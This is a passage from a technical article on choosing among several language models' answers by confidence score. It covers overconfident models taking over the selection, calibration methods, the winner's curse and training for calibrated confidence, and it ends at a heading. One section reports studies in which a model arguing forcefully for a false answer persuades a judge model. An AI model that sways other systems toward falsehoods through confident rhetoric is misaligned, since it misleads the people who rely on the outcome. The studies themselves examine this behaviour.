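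Confidence scores worked better for keeping the candidates different. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also tried starting with the highest- and lowest-scoring programs and repeatedly adding the one whose score was furthest from those already chosen. With all ten models, this repaired 152 to 167 of the Defects4J bugs, depending on the confidence score. On LiveCodeBench it solved 158 to 170 problems, about as many as taking one program from each model. A system that must return a single answer can't use this rule, because the rule relies on the tests to find the correct program among the ten.

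## Whether overconfident models take over the selection

When a system returns the answer with the highest score, each model's share of the choices depends on how its scores compare with the other models' scores. For two models A and B with scores $S_A$ and $S_B$, and a coin toss for ties, B's share is

$$\text{share}_B = \Pr(S_B > S_A) + \tfrac12\Pr(S_B = S_A).$$

Neither model's accuracy appears in the formula. A weak model that reports high scores can therefore take over the selection.

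### A worked example

Suppose that each model uses only two scores:

| | Higher score | Share of its answers | Right | Lower score | Share of its answers | Right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.85 | 60% | 95% | 0.60 | 40% | 65% | 83% |
| Model B | 0.95 | 70% | 75% | 0.70 | 30% | 25% | 60% |

Model A is underconfident, with an average score of 0.75, and B is badly overconfident, with an average of 0.875. Each score still discriminates fairly well among its own model's answers (AUROC 0.76 for A and 0.72 for B). If the two models' scores and errors are independent, there are four cases:

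| A's score | B's score | Share of questions | Highest score wins | Higher true accuracy wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 42% | B, right 75% | A, right 95% |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 18% | A, right 95% | A, right 95% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 28% | B, right 75% | B, right 75% |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 12% | B, right 25% | A, right 65% |

Maximum-confidence selection returns B's answer on 82% of questions and scores 72.6%. That is 10.4 points worse than using A alone and hardly better than choosing a model at random, which would score 71.5%. A selector that used each model's actual accuracy at each confidence score would return B's answer on 28% of questions and score 85.8%.

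The shares depend on the scores the models report, not on their accuracy. If B gave the same answers but reported every score 0.2 lower, its share would fall from 82% to 28% and the system's accuracy would be 85.8%. If B kept its scores but was right 95% of the time when it reported 0.95 and 70% of the time when it reported 0.70, its share would still be 82%, but the system's accuracy would be 92%.

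### When a takeover does harm

A's answer is the better default here, so the question is what happens when the system returns B's answer instead. The accuracy of the selection minus the accuracy of A equals

$$\Pr(\text{B chosen, B right, A wrong}) - \Pr(\text{B chosen, B wrong, A right}).$$

This holds whether or not the models are independent. In the example, choosing B corrects A on 10.0% of questions and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on 20.4%, which gives the loss of 10.4 points.

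Choosing one model most of the time does no harm if the model with the higher score is also more likely to be right. For example, the version of B that is right 95% and 70% of the time is still chosen 82% of the time, but no other way of choosing by these scores would do better. The same is true of two models with similar calibration curves, because the one that reports higher scores more often is also right more often.

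The harm is also small if the overconfident model is the best one. Suppose B gave every answer a score of 0.99 and was right 90% of the time. The system would always return B's answer and score 90%, the same as B alone. The operator would pay for A's answers without using them, and would miss the 93% it could get by choosing A whenever A reports 0.85. Something similar could happen with the chart-reading quiz described earlier, on which GPT-5.6 Sol was more confident than Claude Fable 5 and just as accurate. The system would probably choose Sol's answer most of the time, with little or no loss of accuracy.

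A takeover also matters little when the models tend to be right or wrong on the same questions, because then neither term in the formula can be large. If B were wrong only on questions that A also got wrong, choosing B would never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Adding good models to the pool doesn't protect against an overconfident one. If one weak model always reports 0.99 and nine strong ones never go above 0.95, the weak model is selected every time. In a majority vote, the strong models would usually outvote it.

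### Six models and three handwritten answers

Real pools can contain pairs like A and B. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. Each model had to match the answers to the writers and state its confidence in each match from 0 to 100. Guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

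| Model | Matches right | Average stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

The first two columns come from the plain version of the task. The correlations use pooled data from that version and three others that added a line of context or advice.

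The most accurate model was among the least confident, and the least accurate was the most confident. Lee did not test selection by confidence, but the reported averages and spreads suggest the likely result. If the confidence scores of Fable and DeepSeek were independent and roughly bell-shaped, DeepSeek's would be higher about 99% of the time, so choosing the more confident of the two would score little better than DeepSeek alone. With all six models in the pool, Gemini, DeepSeek or GPT-4o would probably be chosen most of the time, and two of those three did no better than guessing.

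The case study has only three items, on one topic and in one language, so it can't show how common such pairs are. The items were also unusual in that the youngest writer had written the most formal answer, which misled models that associated formality with older writers. DeepSeek assigned that answer to one of the older writers in 38 of 42 attempts. These items resemble the misleading questions in Koriat's experiments with people, on which the more confident person was more often wrong.

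From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy rose from 25% to 63% while average confidence fell from 86% to 64%. A selector choosing between them by confidence would mostly return the older model's answers, which matters to anyone who keeps older models in a pool. Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, while DeepSeek never declined. A selector that needs an answer has to skip a model that declines, so caution further reduces a model's share of the answers.

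Larger question sets show the same spread in overconfidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports results for eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions that include images. The models got between 27.2% and 63.5% right, and all eight were overconfident. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by as much as 59.6 points for another model. These figures imply that the other model averaged at least 87% confidence while getting at most 40% right, and that Sonnet averaged at most 74% confidence. A system that chose the more confident answer would usually pick the other model over Sonnet, whichever was more accurate.

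### Tests of selection by confidence

Few studies directly measure whether overconfident models take over the selection. Tests of confidence-based selection usually report the accuracy of the combined system but not how often each model's answer was chosen. The closest measurement comes from Fradkin and Krishnan's auction, in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview won far more often than the equally successful GPT-5.2. However, each model bid against a random price limit rather than against the other models, so its wins don't show how often it would be chosen over them.

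*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) comes closest to testing the mechanism. Eighteen open models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-OSS, wrote programs for three benchmarks and stated their confidence in each program from 0 to 100. Automatic tests determined which programs were correct. For every pair of models in which exactly one had solved the task, Armstrong measured how often that model was the more confident one, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 50%.

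| Benchmark | Tasks | More confident model was the right one | Confidence-weighted vote returned a correct program | Tasks with a tie for first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 46.5% | 94.5% | 62.2% |
| MBPP | 257 | 49.9% | 87.9% | 59.9% |
| BigCodeBench (hard subset) | 144 | 42.4% | 13.9% | 78.5% |

Stated confidence did no better than a coin toss on any of the three. On BigCodeBench it did worse (interval 39.0% to 45.6%), and models with higher average confidence tended to have lower pass rates (correlation −0.69). By the same measure, the more confident of the two models in the worked example is the right one 52.5% of the time, while always trusting model A would pick the right one 76.5% of the time.

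The vote's accuracy depended on how hard the tasks were. On HumanEval it was high even though confidence was a poor guide, probably because most of the models solved most of the problems. This fits the earlier point that a bad choice does little harm when the models are right on the same questions.

In the votes, a model could also gain an undeserved share through the way ties were broken. Two programs counted as the same answer only if their code was identical, so the vote probably often came down to the highest single score. On most tasks, several answers tied for first place, and the system broke ties by the models' order in a fixed list. On BigCodeBench, a model's place in that list could decide the outcome on more than three quarters of the tasks.

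It isn't clear why the more confident models tended to be less accurate. Nine of the models ran locally in compressed form, and some may have had their input or output cut short. Among the nine cloud-hosted models, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was still negative (−0.57), but the more confident model was right in 45.7% of pairs, with an interval from 40.1% to 51.4% that includes chance. Armstrong did not report how often the vote returned each model's program or compare the vote with the best single model, so we don't know how much overconfident models took over the selection, if they did.

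Selection by confidence can fail even when every model in the pool is the same. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, studied debates in which copies of one model each propose an answer with a confidence score, and the copy with the highest score speaks next. They compared this rule with picking a copy at random from those with a usable answer:

| Model and task | Average confidence | Answers right | AUROC | Most confident copy right | Random copy right |
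|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, olympiad mathematics | 79% | 52% | 0.72 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 73% | 59% | 0.64 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 88% | 49% | 0.54 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, olympiad mathematics | 84% | 49% | 0.44 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

In the two Gemma settings, choosing the most confident copy was 5.6 and 11.2 points worse than choosing at random. Different calibration curves can't explain this, because copies of one model have the same curve. The confidence scores didn't identify the better answer to a given question. So a selection can do worse than chance even when no single model has taken it over.

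In the second row, the AUROC was above chance, but the selection was still below random. As with Xi and colleagues' probe, much of a score's AUROC can come from separating easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question. Jiang and colleagues tested this on the mathematics problems with a predictor trained to recognise correct answers. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence, but it chose a correct answer 49.9% of the time, about the same as the simple rule. Its most useful input was the debate round number, which is the same for every copy when the choice is made.

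### Confidence in debate

In a debate, models read one another's answers and may change their own, so an overconfident model can win by persuading the others as well as by reporting a higher score. Many debate systems assume that a model will lower its confidence when it reads a good counterargument.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested that assumption in 60 debates between ten models on policy questions. Each side gave three speeches and privately stated its chance of winning after each one. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to about 100%. Prasad and Nguyen then repeated the experiment with two copies of the same model on opposite sides:

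| Setup | Confidence after first speech | Confidence after last speech | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, each shown the other's confidence | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two copies, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

Average confidence rose in every setup, even though each side had read the other's arguments. A likely cause is models' bias towards their own answers, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. Initial confidence also varied between models, from 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that overconfidence depended on a model's size or benchmark results. The debates had no correct answers, so they show that models misjudge their chances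 of winning, which may differ from misjudging whether an answer is true.

A judge may not correct the problem. In Agarwal and Khanna (2025), *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, one copy of a model explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral terms, and another argued forcefully for a false one. A third copy read both and chose. To count confident mistakes more heavily, Agarwal and Khanna weighted each judgement by the judge's confidence $c_i$:

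$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{judge chose the false answer on question } i]}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

If a judge is wrong on one question in four, with confidence 0.9 on that question and 0.5 on each of the other three, its confidence-weighted error rate is 0.9/2.4 = 37.5%.

All five judge models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. Most did so least often when the arguments were 90 to 120 words long. The largest, Phi-4, stayed fairly confident even when it was wrong. But the false side always argued forcefully and the true side never did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a confident style from the judge's lack of knowledge. A small model might have chosen many of TruthfulQA's false answers without reading any argument.

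### When sharing confidence helps a debate

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, derived a condition under which sharing confidence should help. In their simplified model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Its belief $p$ is the right answer's share of its total count $S$, and it gives the right answer with probability $p$. In each round, every agent hears all the answers and adds one to the count for each. If the agents are identical, a share $p$ of the answers they hear is right on average, so their expected belief doesn't change. Choi and colleagues proved this in 2025, which means plain debate neither helps nor hurts on average.

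Zhu and colleagues then let each answer add its confidence score to the count instead of one. If the scores heard in a round add up to $\Delta$, and a share $q$ of that total supports the right answer, the new belief $p'$ satisfies

$$p' - p = \frac{\Delta}{S+\Delta}\,(q-p).$$

The belief rises when $q$ is greater than $p$, which happens on average if right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. Under that assumption, Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief never falls. The same equation implies that the expected belief falls if wrong answers have higher confidence.

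An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a $p$ of 0.60. In this example, it receives five answers, three of them right. If all five have the same score, its belief stays at 0.60. If the right answers have scores of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.5, its belief rises to 0.66. If those scores are swapped, it falls to 0.54.

A weak step in the proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. This is exact if the total score heard is always the same, and close if each round adds little to the counts. A bigger limitation for mixed pools is that the agents must be identical. Models A and B from the worked example each give higher scores to their right answers on average, as the theorem requires, but B reports more confidence overall. Of all the confidence the two report, 73% supports the right answer. If A's belief starts at 83%, equal to its accuracy,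 and B's at 60%, a round of debate tends to lower A's belief and raise B's. If the scores matched each model's true accuracy, the 73% would rise to 79%, so debate would still tend to lower A's belief, but by less.

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea by having five copies of one model debate for five rounds, using Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Plain debate scored lower than a majority vote on 11 of 16 combinations of model and question set. They then trained the models to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of others. The trained debaters matched or beat the majority vote on almost every combination, with differences ranging from −0.1 to 6.2 points. Part of that gain came simply from learning to combine answers. When debaters trained with and without confidence started from equally diverse answers, those trained with it scored higher on 15 of the 16 combinations, typically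 by about one point. These results support the theorem's prediction for identical agents, but Zhu and colleagues did not test mixed models.

Debate can also amplify an error even when no agent is unusually confident. If several agents start with the same wrong answer, they can persuade the others to abandon the right one. The agents then agree more than their evidence justifies, and *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) finds that their level of agreement overstates how likely the answer is to be correct.

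Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, reduce an agent's influence by using its past record instead of its stated confidence. Each agent stores earlier debates, retrieves those most like the current one, and estimates the reliability of agent $j$ as

$$c_j = \frac{\sum_k \text{sim}_k\, \zeta_{jk}}{\sum_k \text{sim}_k},$$

where $\text{sim}_k$ is how closely agent $j$'s current response resembles its response in past debate $k$, and $\zeta_{jk}$ is 1 if that earlier response was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the agent was right in the first and last of those debates. Its reliability is then 1.5/2.3 = 0.65. The system labels responses above 0.55 as high confidence and those below 0.45 as low confidence, and the other agents see the labels. An agent can't raise this score by sounding certain, but the method needs to know which past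 answers were right, and it has nothing to go on when a question is unlike any earlier one.

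## Calibrating each model so that scores can be compared

Jin and colleagues use an agent's past answers to decide how far the other agents should trust it. An operator can use the same kind of record to correct the models' scores. The operator runs every model in the pool on questions with known answers and marks each answer right or wrong. The operator then uses these graded answers to fit a separate function for each model that converts its score into an estimate of its accuracy at that score. The system compares these estimates instead of the raw scores.

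### Three ways to fit the function

Temperature scaling is simplest on multiple-choice questions. Before a model gives the options probabilities, it computes a number for each option $k$, called a logit and written $z_k$. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

If two options have logits of 3 and 1, the first gets a probability of 0.88 when $T$ is 1 and 0.73 when $T$ is 2. To find $T$, the operator tries different values on the graded questions and keeps the one that gives the correct options the highest total log-probability. Changing $T$ doesn't reorder the options, so the model's answers stay the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared this method with several others on image and text classifiers. Temperature scaling did best on images, cutting one network's expected calibration error from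 16.5% to 1.3%, and did about as well as the others on text.

Each model needs its own $T$. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests language models as content moderators, the best temperature ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. On a yes-or-no question, these temperatures would turn a raw probability of 0.99 into 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama.

Platt scaling needs only one number per answer, so it also works for stated confidence. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, first clip the stated score $s$ so that it is never exactly 0 or 1. They then convert it to log-odds and pass the result through the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

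$$q = \sigma\Bigl(a\,\log\frac{s}{1-s} + b\Bigr).$$

The operator chooses $a$ and $b$ to maximize the total log-probability of the observed right and wrong marks. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.3$, a stated 0.99 becomes 0.88, 0.90 becomes 0.69 and 0.60 becomes 0.48. Temperature scaling of a yes-or-no score is the special case where $b$ is 0. It always leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so unlike Platt scaling, it can't correct a model that is right 30% of the time when it reports 50%. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) therefore finds little reason to use temperature scaling alone.

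Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. The operator sorts the graded answers by score and gives each right answer a value of 1 and each wrong answer a value of 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the operator replaces both with their average, and repeats this with larger blocks until the values never fall. If five answers with scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 were wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the fitted accuracies are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

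The example also shows a weakness of isotonic regression, which needed only two correct answers to turn a score of 0.8 into certainty. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested this on 15 datasets with XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees. Isotonic regression left a risky excess of confident errors on 11 datasets, compared with 6 for the raw scores and 3 for Platt scaling. In a pool, a model with a fitted accuracy of exactly 1 can't lose a comparison, and its vote has infinite weight under log-odds weighting. An operator who uses isotonic regression should cap the fitted values below 1.

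The choice of calibration method often makes little difference. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) built cascades from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models each cascade recovered across escalation rates. Random escalation scores 0.5 on this measure. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and a method that uses the average accuracy in each band of scores all scored 0.70 on MMLU and between 0.66 and 0.69 on a set of programming problems. Platt scaling still left the small model far from perfectly calibrated, cutting its calibration error on new MMLU questions only from 0.183 to 0.090.

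### What exact calibration curves guarantee

Suppose the operator knew every calibration curve exactly. Write $c_m = g_m(S_m)$ for model $m$'s calibrated score and $a_m$ for its overall accuracy. Assume for now that the other models' scores show nothing about whether $m$ is right beyond what its own score shows. The answer with the highest calibrated score is then right with probability $\max_m c_m$, so the accuracy of the selection is

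$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_m c_m\bigr] \;\ge\; \max_m \mathbb{E}[c_m] \;=\; \max_m a_m.$$

On every question, the largest calibrated score is at least as large as any one model's, so its average over questions is at least as large as that model's average. A model's average calibrated score equals its overall accuracy, because each calibrated score is the model's accuracy when it reports a particular raw score. The selection is therefore at least as accurate as the best single model. In the earlier example with the overconfident model B, the selection was 85.8% accurate, compared with 83% for the better model alone.

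The guarantee may amount to nothing more than a tie. If a model's score has no discrimination, its accuracy is the same at every score, and $c_m$ is always $a_m$. If this holds for every model, the rule always returns the best single model's answer. For two models where A is the better one, the gain over using A alone is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(c_B - c_A,\,0)\bigr],$$

so it comes only from questions on which B's calibrated score is the higher. If A's calibrated scores run from 0.80 to 0.90 and B's from 0.50 to 0.75, the system never returns B's answer, even though both scores discriminate.

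The assumption about the other models' scores is a strong one, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the rest. Consider a model A that always reports 0.70 and a model B that reports 0.80 on half of the questions and 0.40 on the others:

| | Questions where B reports 0.80 | Questions where B reports 0.40 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| B right | 80% | 40% | 60% |

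Both models are perfectly calibrated. Maximum-confidence selection returns B's answer in the first column and A's in the second. Its accuracy is 62.5%, which is 7.5 points lower than always using A, while the formula predicts 75%. Selection does worse because B's confidence is high on the easy questions, where A is even more reliable than B.

The proof holds without the assumption if the operator replaces $c_m$ with the accuracy of model $m$ given all the models' scores together. Estimating that accuracy takes much more data, because ten bands of scores for each of three models give 1,000 combinations.

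Hao and colleagues use a version that takes less computation and depends on one model's score. They sort the graded questions into bands by the first model's score, then subtract the first model's average calibrated score from the second's in each band. The system keeps the first model's answers in the bands where the second model has the smallest advantage. On MMLU, combining a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model beat using either alone. In cascades from a small model to a large one, calibrated scores outperformed raw ones on all five language datasets. The method could still make the mistake in the table, where A's average score is 0.70 in both columns. Comparing the two models' graded accuracy in each band would avoid this mistake.

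### How many graded questions it takes

In practice the operator has only an estimate of each curve. Suppose that for scores between 0.85 and 0.95, model A is right 80% of the time and model B 85%. With $n$ graded answers from each model in this band, the standard error of the difference between their observed accuracies is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20 + 0.85\times0.15}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2875}{n}}.$$

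For the 5-point gap to equal two standard errors, $n$ must be $0.2875 \times (2/0.05)^2 = 460$. If a fifth of each model's answers fall in the band, the operator has to grade 2,300 questions per model to get 460 in the band. Even then, the observed gap will reach two standard errors only half the time. Raising that chance to 84% takes 1,035 answers per model in the band.

Confusing two such close models does little harm, though. With 100 graded answers from each, the estimates would put A ahead of B about 18% of the time. Each mistake lowers accuracy by 5 points on the affected questions, so the average loss is about 0.9 points.

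Studies of calibration methods often find that far fewer examples are enough. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that isotonic regression often worked on mathematics questions with as few as 50. In *BAS* (2026), 50 to 100 were nearly enough, and 25 or fewer gave much worse results. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, needed about 10 examples per type of question for temperature scaling, 20 for Platt scaling and 80 for isotonic regression. These figures describe how quickly the average calibration error falls as examples are added. Temperature and Platt scaling need little data because they use every graded answer to set one or two numbers, but they can be wrong in a particular band if the true curve has a different shape from the one they assume.

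Calibration error is noisy when measured on small samples. In Khan and Misri's simulations, even a perfectly calibrated score could have a measured error of 0.20 on 25 questions and about 0.05 on 681.

Different types of question may need separate calibration functions, each fitted to its own set of graded answers. Khan and Misri studied Laya, a small model that gives a probability to each option in a list, on 1,065 questions that another model had written and labelled. Its calibration error was 0.073 over all questions but averaged 0.143 when measured separately for each type. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five, so the errors partly cancelled in the overall figure. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall error to 0.173, while using a separate one for each type lowered the average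 error within types to 0.073.

Khan and Misri also set a threshold meant to keep errors among accepted answers to 10%. It accepted 6.9% of the answers with the original scores and 46.3% with the corrected ones. Separate thresholds for each type accepted 45.4% with the original scores, so nearly all of the gain came from no longer comparing scores across types.

### Why selection spoils calibration

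The answer that wins a comparison of scores is partly the one whose score happened to be too high. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the size of this effect, known as the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. If $N$ candidates are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest estimate is too high by

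$$\sigma\, m_N$$

on average, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.27 for six and 2.07 for 32. Suppose six models are each right 70% of the time in a band, and the operator estimates this from 100 graded answers per model. The standard error is 4.6 points, so the best-looking model will seem to be right about 76% of the time.

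The overestimate is smaller when the candidates really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives it as $(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,m_N$, where $\sigma$ is now the spread of the measured values and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences.

Grading more questions reduces the errors in the fitted curves, but choosing the highest-scoring answer can spoil calibration even when the curves are exact. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model as a verifier, which reads an answer and gives the probability that it is correct. The verifier was underconfident on individual answers that it scored between 80% and 90%, of which 92% were right. When the system took 32 candidate answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score, only 78% of the returned answers in that band were right, so the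 verifier was overconfident on them.

Shared difficulty can produce a drop of this size. Suppose that 80% of the answers scored at 0.85 belong to easy questions and 97% of those are right, while the other 20% belong to hard questions and 72% of those are right. Overall, 92% are right. An answer is returned only if it scores higher than the other 31 candidates. Suppose each of those has a 9% chance of scoring above 0.85 on an easy question and a 1% chance on a hard one. An answer scored at 0.85 is then returned only 5% of the time on easy questions, because another candidate will probably score higher, but 73% of the time on hard ones. Hard questions therefore account for 77% of the returned answers with that score, and only 78% of all returned answers with that score are right.

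Zhuang and colleagues prove that adding candidates can't raise accuracy at a given winning score, provided that easier questions bring higher scores and that, among answers with the same score, those to easier questions are at least as likely to be right. Their experiments, which paired verifiers calibrated on individual answers with different models that wrote the candidates, were consistent with this. With 16 candidates per question, the returned answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 pairings, and the overconfidence grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs. Thresholds meant to allow 5% errors let through more than that in 44 of 67 pairings when set on individual answers, but in none when set on returned answers.

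They corrected the scores in the same way, by selecting answers to graded questions and calibrating on the selected answers. The correction for selected answers uses the winning score, the number of candidates and the candidates' average score, which indicates how easy the question is. When the verifier score was between 0.8 and 0.9, accuracy was 75.6% if the competing answers had low scores and 98.3% if they had high scores.

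Before the correction, average confidence ranged from 11.7 points below accuracy to 20.5 points above it across 184 settings, which also included cascades. After the correction, it stayed between 2.7 points below accuracy and 2.1 points above it. On datasets that Zhuang and colleagues had not used for fitting, the scores were still up to 6.1 points too high.

In cascades, calibrated models were overconfident by 2.3 to 8.4 points on escalated queries, because those queries are harder than average. Conformal Cascade's tighter bound assumes no such effect.

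Calibrating the returned answers makes the final score more trustworthy, which helps a system decide whether to accept, escalate or abstain, but it doesn't change which answer the system returned. Xu and colleagues also fit a second Platt function after selection. Their method combines answers and stated confidence from five prompts to one model. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, it gave Qwen2.5-7B a calibration error of 0.056, compared with 0.133 for averaging the stated scores. But its accuracy was 44.6%, slightly below the 45.6% from averaging and well below the 55.9% from a majority vote over five ordinary samples.

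Averaging calibrated probabilities tends to make the result underconfident. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites work by Wu and Gales showing that an ensemble of individually calibrated models can be underconfident. Suppose two options are equally likely beforehand, and two calibrated models with independent errors each give the same option a probability of 80%. The average is 80%, but that option is right about 94% of the time.

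### Training models to state better scores

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression leave a model's own ranking of its answers almost unchanged, so they can't supply the discrimination that a gain over the best single model requires. Training can improve discrimination as well as calibration. One common approach is reinforcement learning with a reward such as

$$z - (c - z)^2,$$

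where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the confidence the model stated. The second term is the Brier score of that answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* identifies a problem with this approach. The model learns only from the values it actually tries, and three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers, so training rarely rewarded a low score.

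The paper's method, CalibSFT, adds a stage of ordinary training before the reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model writes 50 answers. If a share $q$ of them is right, the target confidence for an answer is

$$c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z.$$

On a question that the model solves 40% of the time, a right answer gets a confidence target of 0.70 and a wrong one 0.20, so the target reflects both the difficulty of the question and the quality of the answer. Since 61% of the raw targets were 0 or 1, the method draws equal numbers of answers for every target value. The model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't copy its mistakes.

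The experiments used Qwen3-8B and five versions of reinforcement learning. With the reward above, adding CalibSFT cut the average calibration error from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics, which the model was trained on, and from 31.2% to 18.2% on general questions. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions. Calibration error also fell with the other four versions.

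To measure the effect on escalation, the researchers built a cascade from the trained model to the larger Qwen3.7-Flash and tested it on 4,828 mathematics questions. They set the threshold so that the cascade should lose at most 1 or 2 percentage points of accuracy compared with always using the larger model. The table shows the share of questions escalated with a limit of 2 points:

| Reinforcement learning method | Without CalibSFT | With CalibSFT |
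|---|---|---|
| RLCR (the reward above) | 45.9% | 39.2% |
| ReDoubt | 43.1% | 36.3% |
| CoCA | 98.7% | 51.2% |
| DCPO | 82.9% | 33.3% |

The average reduction was 27.7 points, or 12.3 points with a limit of 1 point. Most of the reduction came from CoCA and DCPO, whose scores had been almost useless for deciding what to keep. For the other two methods, the reduction was about 7 points. With CalibSFT, accuracy stayed between 82.4% and 82.8%, compared with 82.6% for the larger model alone.

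These were mathematics questions like those in training. On general questions, a calibration error of about 18% remained, which suggests the method may be less reliable for other uses. The paper didn't compare confidence scores across several trained models, so it doesn't show whether those scores would be comparable in a pool. The method also requires access to a model's weights for training.

### New domains and new versions

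All these corrections depend on future questions resembling the graded ones. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a fitted temperature cut the calibration error on synthetic multiple-choice questions from 0.188 to 0.033, but the same temperature made the probabilities worse on MASSIVE, a public set of requests to voice assistants. On a version of MASSIVE with four options, the average negative log-probability of the right option, for which lower is better, rose from 0.123 to 0.232.

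Randomly splitting the graded questions can hide this problem, because both halves come from the same sources. Khan and Misri recalibrated 33 versions of Laya. The correction lowered the average error within question types for 31 versions when they tested on random held-out questions, but for only 21 when they held out one whole evaluation set at a time. Ma and colleagues found that a function fitted on one dataset can work on a second, while one fitted on the second fails on the first. An operator who expects new kinds of query should therefore test the correction on whole datasets that were not used to fit it.

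A new version of a model can invalidate the correction without any visible failure. Khan and Misri examined 30 retrained versions of Laya, and none included the table of temperatures for each question type. In the released version, the software raised a stored temperature of 0.10 to 0.50, the lowest value it allowed. Changing the software that runs a model may also invalidate the correction. Zhuang and colleagues found that their model chose the same top option more than 99% of the time under two programs, but they caution that its probabilities may differ.

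An operator who uses a model through a company's service may not know when it changes. Lee's handwriting test suggests how wrong an old correction could become, although it compared two separate models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than one model before and after an unannounced change. A correction fitted to GPT-4o would lower its average score from 86% to roughly 25%. Since the correction can't reverse the order of scores, it would lower Sol's average from 64% to roughly 25% or less, although Sol got 63% of the matches right. The system would then almost always pass over Sol, the better model.

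Rerunning a fixed set of questions every week would reveal a change in a model's scores without any new grading, but it would miss a drop in accuracy that left the scores unchanged. To detect a 5-point drop in accuracy in a single band, the operator would again need about 460 graded answers from before the change and as many from after it.

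## Agreement between models and the errors they share

A calibration curve gives a model's average accuracy at each confidence score, but not which answers with that score are wrong. Comparing the model's answers with another model's may help identify them, and it requires no answer key. The comparison matters most when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, because its sampling agreement is then 100%.

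### Disagreement as a warning

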